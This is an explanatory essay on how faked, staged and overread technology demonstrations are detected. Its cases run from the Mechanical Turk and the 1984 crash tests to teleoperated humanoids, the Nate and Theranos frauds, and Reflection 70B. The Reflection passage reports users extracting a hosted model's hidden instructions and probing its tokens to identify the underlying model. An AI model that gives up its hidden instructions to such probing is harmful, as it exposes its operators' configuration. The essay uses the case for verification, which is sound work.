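# How faked and staged technology demonstrations are detected, and which checks work for AI

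## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

In a technology demonstration, a presenter shows a system at work under conditions the presenter controls, and expects it to succeed. Companies use demonstrations to win customers and investors, and public bodies use them to reassure voters. *Tech*, Eckel and Ernst's (2023) introduction to a journal issue on the subject, reports that "Demo or die" was a common saying at the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s. It also repeats the sociologist Bruno Latour's name for such events, "theatres of proof".

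Demonstrations have long required people to trust what they could not see. The historian Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, describes how Robert Boyle and his colleagues in the early Royal Society did most of their experiments in private houses. People who weren't there had to decide whether to believe those who were. Bringing in witnesses partly solved this problem. With an AI system, even witnesses see only the output, such as an arm moving or text appearing on a screen, while the computation that may or may not be responsible runs somewhere else.

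A test, unlike a demonstration, is a trial that the system could fail, with conditions and a pass mark set beforehand. In *Put to the Test*, the sociologists Stark and Marres define a test as an attempt to bring out properties that may be unknown. A well-rehearsed presenter is not attempting that. One event can be both a demonstration and a test, as was the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, and the champion Lee Sedol. Eckel and Ernst describe the match as an AI demonstration presented as a competition. DeepMind arranged the publicity, but the rules of Go were fixed, Lee was trying to win, and the program lost one of the five games.

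### The six parts of a capability claim

People usually watch a demonstration to judge a capability claim, a statement that a system can do a task under specified conditions, with a specified reliability, cost and degree of human help. Most claims leave out several of these details. Suppose a company posts a ninety-second video, captioned "Our robot does the laundry," in which a humanoid robot takes a crumpled T-shirt from a basket, folds it on a table and lays it on a pile. Suppose also that the footage is genuine, with a real robot and a real shirt.

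| Part of the claim | What a viewer knows after watching |
|---|---|
| Task | This robot's hands folded one T-shirt. |
| System | Open. The software may be the company's product, a research prototype or another firm's model. |
| Conditions | Open. The robot may cope with any shirt in any room, or only with this shirt on this table. |
| Human help | Open. A person in the next room may have steered the arms. |
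| Reliability | Open. It may have been the first attempt or the fortieth. |
| Cost | Open. The viewer sees no price, no engineers' hours and perhaps not even the true speed. |

The video leaves five of the six parts open, although nothing in it is untrue. Even the task it shows is narrower than the caption, since laundry includes socks and fitted sheets. A complete claim would be, for example, that the model now on sale, with its standard software, folds adult T-shirts in homes new to it, with nobody steering or stepping in, 95 times out of 100, in under two minutes and for less than a dollar a shirt. Someone could find that claim to be false, which is what makes it possible to verify. Verification here means checking whether a specific claim is true, either by someone other than the claimant or by a method that does not rely on the claimant's word.

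### Faked, staged and overread

A demonstration is faked if the claimed system did not produce the result. The laundry video would be fake if the company credited its software when a person was controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation). A demonstration is staged if the system did the work, but in undisclosed conditions that made success much easier. For example, the team might have starched the shirt, or filmed all day and kept one take.

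The third case is the overread demonstration, in which the presenter is honest but the audience draws a wider conclusion than the demonstration supports. For example, a laboratory can state plainly that its robot folded one kind of shirt on one table, and a headline writer can still claim that robots can now do housework.

Whether a demonstration is fake depends largely on what its makers disclose. Footage of a remotely steered robot is fake if the caption claims the robot is acting on its own, but honest if the caption says that a person is steering it and the video is meant to show how good its mechanical hands are. A viewer who asks only whether a video is "real" will therefore miss most of what can go wrong, and may also accuse people who hid nothing.

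### Two crashes in 1984

In a 1988 article on public experiments, the British sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from displays. In an experiment, on his account, the people doing the work don't know how it will turn out, and specialists may argue afterwards about what it meant. In a display, the presenters want to convince an audience and have practised until they are nearly sure of the result. His two cases both date from 1984, and he and a colleague later retold them in *Crash!* (Collins and Pinch, 2002).

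The first example is a test of the steel containers, called flasks, in which Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail. Much of the public disliked these shipments. The Board had tested scale models, but *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, in The Railway Magazine, recounts that critics thought models were not enough and wanted to see the real thing. The Board had resisted full-size tests because of the expense, but it gave way. In March 1984 its engineers dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto an anvil. On 17 July, on a test track at Old Dalby in Leicestershire, they crashed a 140-tonne locomotive and three coaches into the flask at 100 miles an hour.

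More than 300 reporters and photographers watched. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today*, by the engineers Tso, Vince and Young (2007), reports that the blow threw the flask about 55 metres and that the pressure inside fell from 0.69 megapascals to 0.688, a drop barely within the accuracy of the gauge. If the drop was real, the flask lost about half a litre of water. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera that if people were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything." Collins and Pinch interpret this as a claim that the crash had shown the flasks to be safe.

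The event was a display in Collins's sense. The Central Electricity Generating Board's brochure and data pack for guests, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), said the purpose was to "demonstrate its confidence" in the transport of spent fuel. The pack reported that the flask had stayed intact in every model test of the collision, and predicted that a train would hit it with about half the peak force of the nine-metre drop test. The predicted force was lower because a locomotive crumples and spreads the blow over time, while the anvil in a drop test does not yield. Tso and colleagues report that instruments on the day measured a peak force of 29 meganewtons, about 40 percent of the 75 meganewtons in the drop test. According to The Railway Magazine, the flask on the track had already survived the drop test.

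None of this makes the crash a fake, or even staged in the sense above. The Board told its guests, for example, that it had taken the wheel assemblies off the flask's wagon, and its calculations suggested that the wagon made little difference to the peak force. The crash also let the engineers compare the official drop test with a realistic accident and check their models against a full-size event. *Nuclear waste transport*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, shows that a transport minister, David Mitchell, later cited the programme that ended in the crash as evidence that the Board's methods of testing flasks were effective, which is a much narrower claim than that the flasks are safe.

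Critics have focused on the gap between those two statements. Their fullest list of objections came much later, in Greenpeace UK's *Risks and Hazards Arising in the Transportation of Irradiated Fuel* (2006), a review by the consulting engineer John Large. It covers flask safety in general, but most of its objections apply to the crash too. Large's main worry was fire. The international rules require a flask to withstand 30 minutes at 800°C, and he argued that a train burning in a tunnel could exceed that, which a collision in an open field does not test. He also pointed to viaducts far higher than nine metres, and to rigid bridge abutments that would not crumple as a locomotive does. The crash also used only one type of flask, the one for Magnox fuel from Britain's older reactors, which had steel walls that Large put at about 280 millimetres. Flasks for the newer gas-cooled reactors had 90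 millimetres of structural steel and a lead lining.

The Board's engineers had considered some of this. Tso and colleagues describe a survey of the rail routes that put the chance of a fall of more than 20 metres onto rock at about one in a hundred million per year, and the frequency of a collision like the staged one at about once in 75,000 years. But these were calculations, and people who had rejected calculations and asked for a real demonstration saw one only for the collision.

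The second crash took place on 1 December at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Passengers in air accidents often survived the impact and then died in the fire. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hoped to prevent this with anti-misting kerosene, jet fuel with an additive meant to suppress the fireball. The FAA and NASA flew an empty Boeing 720 by remote control into a dry lakebed. NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* states the aim as testing the fuel in a "so-called survivable impact". The aircraft was meant to slide into steel cutters that would open its wings and spill the fuel.

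According to NASA (2009), the test did not go as planned. The left wing dropped and hit the ground short of the cutters, and the aircraft swung to an angle of about 45 degrees. One cutter then destroyed an engine on the right wing, and the spilled fuel caught fire at once. Flames engulfed the fuselage, and crews needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely. The FAA gave up trying to make airlines use the additive.

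Despite the name, this was an experiment. The organisers had promising results from small-scale trials but did not know what would happen with a whole aircraft. NASA's *Left Wing of Boeing 720 Drops During CID*, a photograph caption, states without qualification that the crash showed the fuel to be ineffective in reducing the spread or intensity of fire. The additive's supporters disagreed, arguing that the fire would have burned hotter without it. Their objection had some merit, because the impact the organisers had designed never happened. The crash therefore did not test whether the fuel would resist ignition when it spilled from a torn wing with no wrecked engine beside it. A second run might have settled the matter, but there was none. NASA's Albion Bowers told Quartz's *NASA made airliners safer by blowing one up in 1984* that few airframes are available for that kind of work. Air Facts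 Journal's *Intentionally crashing a Boeing* (2016) calls the experiment "bold but ill-conceived".

The organisers of the flask demonstration knew what to expect, while the airliner demonstration departed from its plan within moments of the plane touching the ground. On film, though, both show a violent impact followed by its result, an intact flask or a burning airliner, so viewers could easily take the first as proof and the second as disproof.

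### How far a showing should move belief

Statisticians have a measure for this, the likelihood ratio. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't help decide the question, however impressive it looks. Multiplying your starting odds by the ratio gives your updated odds. A starting belief of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

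The laundry robot discussed earlier is claimed to fold 95 shirts in 100, unaided, in a home it has never been in. This example assumes that the only alternative is a robot that folds half of them, and that a viewer initially gives the claim a 20 percent chance of being true. If the claim is true, the company can almost certainly produce a good video. If it is false, the company can very probably still produce one, since its staff can keep filming until a shirt comes out well. Reasonable guesses for these chances are 95 percent and 80 percent. A good video is therefore about 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true (0.95 ÷ 0.80), so seeing one raises the odds of the claim from 0.25 to 0.30, and the viewer's belief from 20 percent to 23 percent.

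Now suppose that a visitor arrives unannounced, takes the robot to a flat she chose that morning, and gives it ten of her own shirts to fold. She has decided beforehand that nine good folds is a pass. A robot that folds correctly 95 percent of the time has about a 91 percent chance of passing, while one that succeeds half the time has about a 1 percent chance. A pass is therefore about 85 times as likely with the better robot, and it raises the belief that this is the better robot from 20 percent to just over 95. A failure lowers that belief to about 2 percent. The video could not have lowered it in this way because a company does not post the bad takes, and a success is weak evidence when viewers were unlikely to see a failure.

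The answer depends on which alternative is being considered. A robot that works 80 percent of the time would pass the visitor's test 38 percent of the time. The ratio for that comparison is only 2.4, so ten shirts are too few to distinguish a very good robot from a fairly good one.

The same reasoning applies to the crashes. If you were worried about a long fire in a tunnel, the flask would have survived Old Dalby whether or not the worry was justified, so the ratio was close to 1. If you suspected that scale models mislead and that a full-size flask might split open, the crash was real evidence, though the drop in March had been stronger evidence. In the aircraft crash, a cutter driven through an engine might well have started a large fire whether or not the additive worked, so the fire was weaker evidence against the fuel than the pictures suggested.

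The ratio also has to be combined with the starting odds. Shapin notes that John Locke advised weighing the credibility of a witness together with the credibility of what the witness reported, and the starting odds account for the second of these. Two people who agree about how little a video proves can still disagree about the robot if they started with different odds.

### The opposite error

Those starting odds can be too low, and doubting a real capability is as much a mistake as believing in a false one. If the additive's supporters were right, the FAA doubted a real capability in 1984.

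The best-known case is the aeroplane. Wilbur and Orville Wright made their first powered flights in December 1903, and by October 1905 Wilbur could stay up for more than half an hour over a pasture near Dayton, Ohio. They then stopped flying for two and a half years and kept the machine out of sight while they looked for buyers. In January 1906 the magazine *Scientific American* doubted the whole story, arguing that American reporters would surely have found out about such flights. In this likelihood argument, the magazine underestimated the chance of silence if the flights were real, because inventors with a secret to sell had good reason to keep quiet. Later that year it used a better check, writing to people the brothers had named as witnesses, who confirmed the flights. In Europe the doubts lasted until 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew over a racecourse near Le Mans for less than two minutes.

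The demonstration at Le Mans proved that the aeroplane could be controlled in the air, because nobody had a way to fake a man steering one in circles in front of a crowd. It showed very little about endurance or load. The US Army wanted to know about those, and the tests in its contract included an hour aloft with two people on board. Orville Wright passed them in July 1909.

In November 2025 the Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked so naturally that many viewers thought there was a person inside. The company cut open the covering of the robot's leg on stage and showed the machinery. This was very strong evidence against that suspicion, since cutting open a costume would have exposed the person wearing it. It did not show whether anyone was controlling the robot remotely, how often it fell over or what it cost.

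The lower the starting odds, the stronger the evidence has to be. Someone who gives every new AI claim a one in 100 chance of being true needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. The visitor's ten shirts, with a ratio of 85, would fall slightly short. Someone who starts at one in five needs a ratio of only 4.

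## Hidden human operators

The simplest way to fake a capable machine is to have a person do its work. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official at the Habsburg court, did this in 1770 with a chess-playing automaton. The machine was nicknamed the Turk because its life-size wooden figure wore Ottoman dress. The figure sat behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top and moved the pieces with its left arm. The Turk beat most of its opponents. Kempelen and a later owner, the showman Johann Mälzel, exhibited it in Europe and North America until the 1830s, always with a strong chess player hidden inside.

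Before each game the exhibitor opened the cabinet to suggest that nobody was inside, showing every part of it but never all at once. He unlocked a narrow door at the front left, which revealed clockwork, then opened a small door at the back and held up a candle so that light shone through the gears. Meanwhile the player sat on a sliding seat in the larger compartment on the right, whose doors were still shut. The exhibitor locked the back door, the player slid left behind the clockwork, and the exhibitor then opened the right-hand doors to show a nearly empty space. A drawer along the bottom was shallower than it looked, which left room for the player's legs.

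Once the doors were shut, the player worked by candlelight. Magnets in the chessmen pulled on small pieces of metal hanging under the board, so he could tell which piece had moved. He then used a set of levers to move the figure's arm and play his reply.

Outsiders worked out much of how the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, hid its human player. In 1821 Robert Willis published drawings showing that a grown man could fit in the cabinet and that the fixed order of opening the doors would hide him. In 1827 two boys on a roof in Baltimore saw Mälzel's assistant, the chess player William Schlumberger, climb out after a show. A local newspaper printed the story, but others took it for a publicity stunt and the tour went on. Edgar Allan Poe pointed out in an 1836 essay that nobody ever saw Schlumberger during a game, and that performances in Richmond had stopped while he was ill.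 Poe correctly concluded that a person operated the machine, though one of his arguments, that a true machine would win every game, was bad. The details came from people close to the machine. A French magazine printed an account in 1834 that seems to have come from a former operator, and in 1857 the son of the last owner described the mechanism in full.

### Operators at a distance

The operator of a modern robot can sit in another building, whereas Kempelen's hidden chess player had to fit inside the machine. The remote operator can wear a virtual-reality headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, while the robot's arms copy the operator's arm movements.

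On 10 October 2024, Tesla brought prototypes of its Optimus humanoid robot to a party at a film studio in Burbank, California, where they poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. Chief executive Elon Musk told the crowd that Optimus was "not a canned video", which was true, but he did not mention any operators. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the robots' interactions with guests. The robots used AI to walk by themselves. One of the sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the party, too late to get the software ready. Tesla did not immediately respond to the reporters' questions.

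Some guests had already found out by asking. Entrepreneur's *‘Not Yet Fully Autonomous’* quotes an Optimus that told a guest, "Today, I am assisted by a human." It also reports the news site Electrek's observation that a Tesla employee with a signalling device stood near each robot. The person speaking through the robot had evidently not been told to lie, so the concealment was weak. But people watching the webcast could not question the robots. The investor Gene Munster accepted that the robots were remotely controlled and said he had been "fooled", but he still thought the event gave a glimpse of what such products could become.

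Fortune (2025) reported in December that Musk had since made a more definite claim, describing a video of Optimus practising martial arts as "AI, not tele-operated". That rules out a person steering the robot as it moved, but doesn't establish how much the robot had rehearsed the routine.

The robot company 1X was more open with its customers about human operators. It began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a home humanoid priced at $20,000 or $499 a month. The product page promises "basic autonomy" for early owners, and says that for complex tasks NEO does not know, a company "Expert" can supervise the robot remotely at scheduled times. 1X also let Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal try the robot. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that a person in a headset controlled NEO throughout, and that it took two minutes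 to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher. An October article in Fortune (2025) confirms that NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously.

Even so, many people felt betrayed because operators had controlled NEO in large parts of the launch videos, according to *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* on the robotics blog It Can Think. Someone who sees only a clip won't see a disclosure on the order page.

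Some companies disclose that a person is controlling their robot, while others leave it unclear. At a 2025 robotics conference in Hangzhou, the Chinese startup Sharpa had a robot deal blackjack under remote control. At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026, an engineer steered Boston Dynamics' new Atlas humanoid as it walked around the stage and waved, and the company said so. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a robotics newsletter in October, notes that a promotional video of Unitree's H2-X humanoid lifting a car off a trapped person never shows whether anyone was steering.

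### What a steered robot can show

Companies can fairly answer complaints about teleoperation by pointing out that the hardware is real. If an operator can fold a shirt with a robot's hands, the motors, joints and cameras are good enough for folding shirts, and only the software is missing. Teleoperation can also expose weak hardware. Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter that surveyed the field around September, describes TWIST, a system that researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University used to control a humanoid robot's whole body. The robot's motors tended to overheat after five to ten minutes.

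The other reply is that operators produce training data. A person steers the robot through a task many times while the system records the camera images and the movements. A model then learns to produce similar movements from similar images. The startup Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out from 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. According to *It Can Think*, 1X is betting that robots in many different homes, with skilled operators on call, will supply enough varied data for a general model. The method has gaps because a robot's sense of touch is hard to pass back to the operator, who therefore can't respond to it.

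Both replies justify using operators but not hiding them. A customer who pays $20,000 for a robot to do the laundry needs to know how good the software is and whether a stranger will see inside the house.

### What robots did without operators by late 2026

Not every impressive robot has a hidden operator. Understanding AI reports that nobody was steering the Unitree humanoids that did backflips at China's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. It adds that dancing is easier for a robot than handling objects, because the floor doesn't move or change shape.

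Robots have also become better at handling objects. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening doors, peeling an orange and making a peanut butter sandwich. Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them. The robots succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and usually took four to ten times as long as a person. In January Holson set a harder list, which included making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of the new challenges.

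Robots were also doing paid work, mostly in narrow jobs. In a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse, a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to move each box from a shelf to a chute. Galbot said that newer installations were twice as fast and that the robot needed five minutes of training for each new product. At a conference in March 2026, the startup Generalist showed two robot arms putting a phone into its box and taking it out. Roboticists admired this because the company said it had prepared for only a few days and had not trained the robot in the hall. In August, Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from one human demonstration.

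Home robots were further behind. 1X has announced that its NEO robot can turn any prompt into new actions, even without prior examples. But The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the factory's first robots would be tested internally before any were delivered to customers. Understanding AI expected that the home deployments planned for the end of 2026 would be limited and that some would rely heavily on remote operators.

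### The Nate case

Software makes concealment even easier because the user sees only a screen. Albert Saniger founded the company Nate in 2018 to build an app meant to complete checkout at any online shop with a single tap. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices investment fraud, sued him, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The following account is based on their allegations.

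Nate told investors that its assistant could buy things online "without human intervention". According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that the automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were entering the orders by hand.

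Before the investor put in $4 million, one of its employees tested the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. But it would have gone through whether software or a contractor typed in the address, so the test had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete those investors' orders promptly.

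In June 2021, as Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger in an internal message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn the company began using simple bots for some orders, though it had disparaged such bots when pitching to investors. A news article cast doubt on its use of AI in June 2022, and Nate shut down in January 2023. The charges came more than two years later, which was too late to save the investors' money, though prosecution may deter other founders.

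MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Saniger had pleaded not guilty. He is free on a $250,000 bond. In *The First Real Test*, published in June, the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026) called his prosecution the first case over AI claims to investors that was heading for trial instead of a settlement. Pretrial motions were due in September, and a status conference was set for 5 November.

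### Five checks and what defeats them

Cutting the network link is the most direct check for a remote operator. A visitor can take a robot into a room that blocks radio signals, or disconnect a computer, and then give it a task she has only just chosen. If it succeeds, nobody outside is doing the work. The check misses an operator inside the room or the machine, so Kempelen's automaton would have passed. It also misses a remote operator who uses a second, hidden radio, if the visitor merely switches off the one she knows about. A failure proves little, because many AI models run in distant data centres and cutting the link stops a genuine product too. Leaving open only the connection to the company's server doesn't solve this, because the server can forward the task to a person.

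Response times can help reveal whether a person is secretly doing the work. People need about a fifth of a second to react to something they see, and few can type 100 words a minute. If a program writes a new 500-word answer to an unexpected question in ten seconds, nobody is typing it, because that would require 3,000 words a minute. Saniger allegedly told an investor that Nate took ten seconds on average to process an order, and the SEC says manual processing would have taken substantially longer. An investor who could see when the shop received each order might have noticed the discrepancy. A company can defeat this check by promising only slow results or by having staff pick from prepared answers. Slow responses don't prove that a person is involved, since robots are often slow and some AI models work on a problem for minutes or hours. Fast reactions don't rule out a robot's human operator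 either, since a humanoid that catches its balance faster than anyone could react may be using an automatic reflex while a person steers everything else.

Sending many requests at once tests whether there are enough people. Suppose that a task takes a person two minutes, that each worker handles one task at a time, and that 1,000 requests arrive together. The number of staff depends on how long the customers will wait:

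staff needed = requests × share needing a person × minutes per task ÷ minutes allowed

| All answers due within | Staff if people do every task | Staff if people do 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1,000 | 50 |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 34 | 2 |

If the answers all come back within ten seconds, people who need two minutes to do each task from scratch could not have produced them, however many were working. If a new batch of 1,000 tasks arrives every two minutes, day and night, the company would need 1,000 people working at all times to answer by hand, or about 4,200 employees on 40-hour weeks. Few companies could hide or afford that many.

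A company can defeat the load test with a queue or a cap on requests, but honest companies also use both because their computing power is limited. The test also has to look like ordinary traffic. Nate would have put requests from an investor's own email address on its VIP list, and a few requests would not have strained a call centre with hundreds of workers. The equivalent test for robots is to watch a whole fleet working at once, since one robot needs only one operator.

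Changing the task without warning is a good way to expose a recorded routine or a robot that has learned to handle only one shirt, but not a hidden operator, because people cope with surprises better than most machines do. A robot bartender that smoothly handles an odd request should therefore raise suspicion of an operator, although this inference is getting weaker as models learn new tasks from a single example. A better test for a hidden operator is one that is easy for software and hard for people, such as asking a text system to answer in a dozen languages within seconds. A hidden worker using an AI model could still pass this test.

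The remaining check is to look for the human operators. Poe did this when he noticed that the shows stopped while Schlumberger was ill. At a company, the evidence would be payrolls, contracts with call centres, operators' workstations, and logs of who or what completed each task. Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate and, if accurate, would have shown how much was automated. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and called the data a trade secret. Most of Nate's employees did not know the rate, so interviewing a few of them might not have helped. Finding the workers is not always enough either, because they may have a legitimate job. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the case, Saniger said after the 2022 article that Nate used people only for such things as payment risk, labelling data and a few "edge cases". An inspector would need the logs to tell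 whether workers did only those tasks or everything.

### Partial help and honest labels

Partial help is harder to expose than full control because the machine does most of the work. It can pass the speed test on easy tasks and carry on for a while without a network. If people handle one task in 20, partial help needs only a twentieth of the staff that full control does, as the table shows. If those tasks come at random, a visitor who watches ten tasks has a 60 percent chance of seeing no human help. She would have to watch 59 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and she might not recognise it.

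Even partial help can make a robot look much more reliable than it is. If a robot succeeded on its own half the time and an operator rescued every failure, viewers would see it finish every task. Seeing a robot do one thing unaided can also make it easier to believe that it does everything unaided, as when the Optimus robots walked among the guests on their own and seemed to be pouring the drinks on their own too.

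Words such as "AI-powered" and "autonomous" are too vague to rule out a hidden human operator. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, told Ars Technica for *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* that viewers should be very doubtful unless a company or paper says explicitly that a robot is completely autonomous. He also advised checking the playback speed and whether the robot had already practised in the place where it was filmed.

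A useful label would go further and give numbers. It would state whether people steered the robot, chose its next step, approved its plans or rescued it from mistakes. It would give the share of tasks and of working time that involved this help, the number of machines each operator looked after, whether the system needs a network connection, and what training it had on that particular task. For a laundry robot it might read: "In 400 consecutive folds in March, the robot's software made every movement in 368. A remote operator took over in the other 32, for 6 percent of the running time. One operator watched eight robots. The robot had not practised in these homes. The video plays at normal speed." Someone with the robot's logs could show such a label to be false. 1X's page tells buyers that people will sometimes help, which is more than Tesla's guests heard from the stage, but its phrase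 "basic autonomy" doesn't specify how often.

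## Other makers' products passed off as one's own

A demonstration can be fake even when a machine does the work, if another company built the machine. The checks for hidden operators don't help, because a relabelled product answers quickly and works with the network cable unplugged. An inspector has to find out who made the product.

### The Hanxin chip

On 26 February 2003, Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiaotong University, presented a chip called Hanxin 1 at a press conference hosted by the city government. It was a digital signal processor, which handles sound and other signals in mobile phones, and its makers promoted it as the first entirely Chinese high-performance chip of its kind. A panel of senior scientists called it a milestone, and Chen's company announced orders for more than a million. China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006) describes Chen smiling for the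 cameras at such events and holding up a glass-like plate of chips.

In *從「漢芯事件」看中國的科學腐敗*, an essay on scientific corruption in China, Cong Cao (2008) draws on Chinese press investigations to describe how Chen faked the Hanxin chip. In August 2002 Chen bought ten Motorola DSP56858 chips through his brother in the United States. He had labourers sand off the word "MOTOROLA" and a packaging company print the Hanxin name in its place, then built an MP3 player to show the chip working. He also obtained false certificates that Chinese firms had manufactured, packaged and tested the chip.

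His colleagues exposed him. One or more of them wrote to the government in December 2005, and an account of the fraud appeared online in January 2006. The university called the account a fabrication and threatened legal action, but fired him in May after a government inquiry. China Daily's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006) reports the finding that he had deceived appraisal teams from the university, the city and the national ministries. By then, according to Cao, he had collected more than 100 million yuan for over 40 projects.

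Accounts differ on what the inquiry established about the chip. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that the university identified it as a Motorola design. IT World Canada's *Chinese researcher fakes chip* attributes the claim of relabelling to the Chinese media, and reports that investigators found Hanxin 1 could not play MP3 files. Both could be true if Chen's team had its own weaker chip and used Motorola's in the demonstration. The inquiry also found that a later version, Hanxin 4, relied on another company's processor core. Chip designers routinely license such cores, usually without claiming to have invented them.

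The MP3 player was poor evidence because any adequate signal processor can play music. Cao argues that an expert could easily have exposed the fraud by measuring the chip's behaviour and comparing it with the specifications of products already on sale, or by asking which factory had made it and what products the million ordered chips were going into.

### Theranos and its analysers

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, claimed that its own small analyser could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. The SEC alleged in 2018 that the device had never handled more than about 12 of the more than 200 tests the company offered. Theranos ran another 50 to 60 on commercial analysers that it had modified to take finger-prick samples. For the rest, it used ordinary commercial machines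 or sent the blood to outside laboratories.

Staff diluted finger-prick samples because they were too small for the modified machines, which included Siemens analysers. This lowered the concentration of the substance they wanted to measure, sometimes below the range for which the manufacturer had designed the machine, and made the results less reliable.

Theranos also staged or faked some demonstrations for visitors. Former employees have described pricking a visitor's finger and putting the blood into a Theranos device, then taking it out after the visitor left the room and testing it on conventional equipment. At Holmes's trial in 2021, prosecutors presented emails about demonstration software that hid error messages. They also presented evidence of a "null" setting, in which the device ran without testing any blood.

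A visitor who compared the result with another laboratory's would have learned only that the blood had been measured properly, perhaps on the same Siemens model. Customers had a better clue, because for many tests staff drew blood from the arm with a needle, which the device was supposed to make unnecessary. But staff might also have used needles if the device was real and not yet ready for every test. John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal learned from insiders that Theranos was using its own device for only a small fraction of its tests, and reported this in October 2015.

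### The robot dog in New Delhi

In February 2026 Galgotias, a private Indian university, showed a four-legged robot called Orion at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The Express Tribune's *Indian university leaves AI summit after presenting Chinese robot as its own* quotes Neha Singh, a professor of communications, telling the state broadcaster that the robot "has been developed by the Centre of Excellence at Galgotias University." India's IT minister shared pictures of the robot in a post praising the country's "sovereign models" and later deleted the post, according to Alt News' *Galgotias fiasco*.

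Internet users quickly recognised the robot as a Go2 from the Chinese company Unitree, which sells it from $1,600. *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (Roy, 2026) reports that officials told the university to take down its stand the day after the broadcast. Singh said she had never explicitly claimed that the university built the dog. The university first complained of a "propaganda campaign", then apologised and said she had been "ill-informed".

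Orion was easy to identify because the Go2 is common in research laboratories and has a distinctive body, whereas chips look much alike. A new plastic shell on the robot might have fooled the viewers. The match also showed only who made the hardware, and a university could buy a Go2, write its own software for it and honestly demonstrate that software.

### Reflection 70B

An AI model can't be recognised by its appearance. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, founder of the startup OthersideAI, released Reflection 70B, a language model he had made by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. He promoted it as the world's best open-source model and published benchmark scores to support the claim. Outsiders could download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or send questions to a privately hosted version.

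The downloadable version disappointed people almost at once. On 7 September the testing company Artificial Analysis found that it seemed to do worse than the Llama model it was built on, according to Air Street Press' *Reflections on Reflection*. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, admitted within days that he could not reproduce the scores, Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* reports. Shumer later conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported," in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024).

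The hosted version raised a different suspicion, that it was really Anthropic's model Claude. *Report*, a discussion that the user gileneo opened on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists the evidence. Users had got the system to reveal its hidden instructions and give answers that pointed to Claude. They had also studied its tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Different makers' models divide words differently, so a tester can ask for a long word, limit the answer to a few tokens and see where it breaks off.

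The tokens were the strongest evidence. A Llama model trained on text that Claude wrote might well say that it is Claude, but it would still divide words into tokens as Llama does. One user in the discussion blamed a faulty connection at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Another replied that OpenRouter had only forwarded the requests to Shumer's private server. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* gives Chaudhary's answer that he could reproduce some of the odd behaviour, but that the service ran on Glaive's own computers, used no connection to Claude and filtered no words. The low scores are beyond dispute. The substitution is likely but unproven, and the server's logs could have settled the question.

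### Testing a service against the original

Most customers reach a language model through an API, a connection over which their software sends a prompt and gets text back. They choose a model by name but cannot see which model answers. A provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one named, or by quantising the named model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run.

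*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to check this when an original copy of the model is available. The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue. She sends each prompt about ten times to the service and ten times to a copy of the model that she runs herself from the published weights. She needs repeats because these models choose words partly at random, so even identical copies give different answers.

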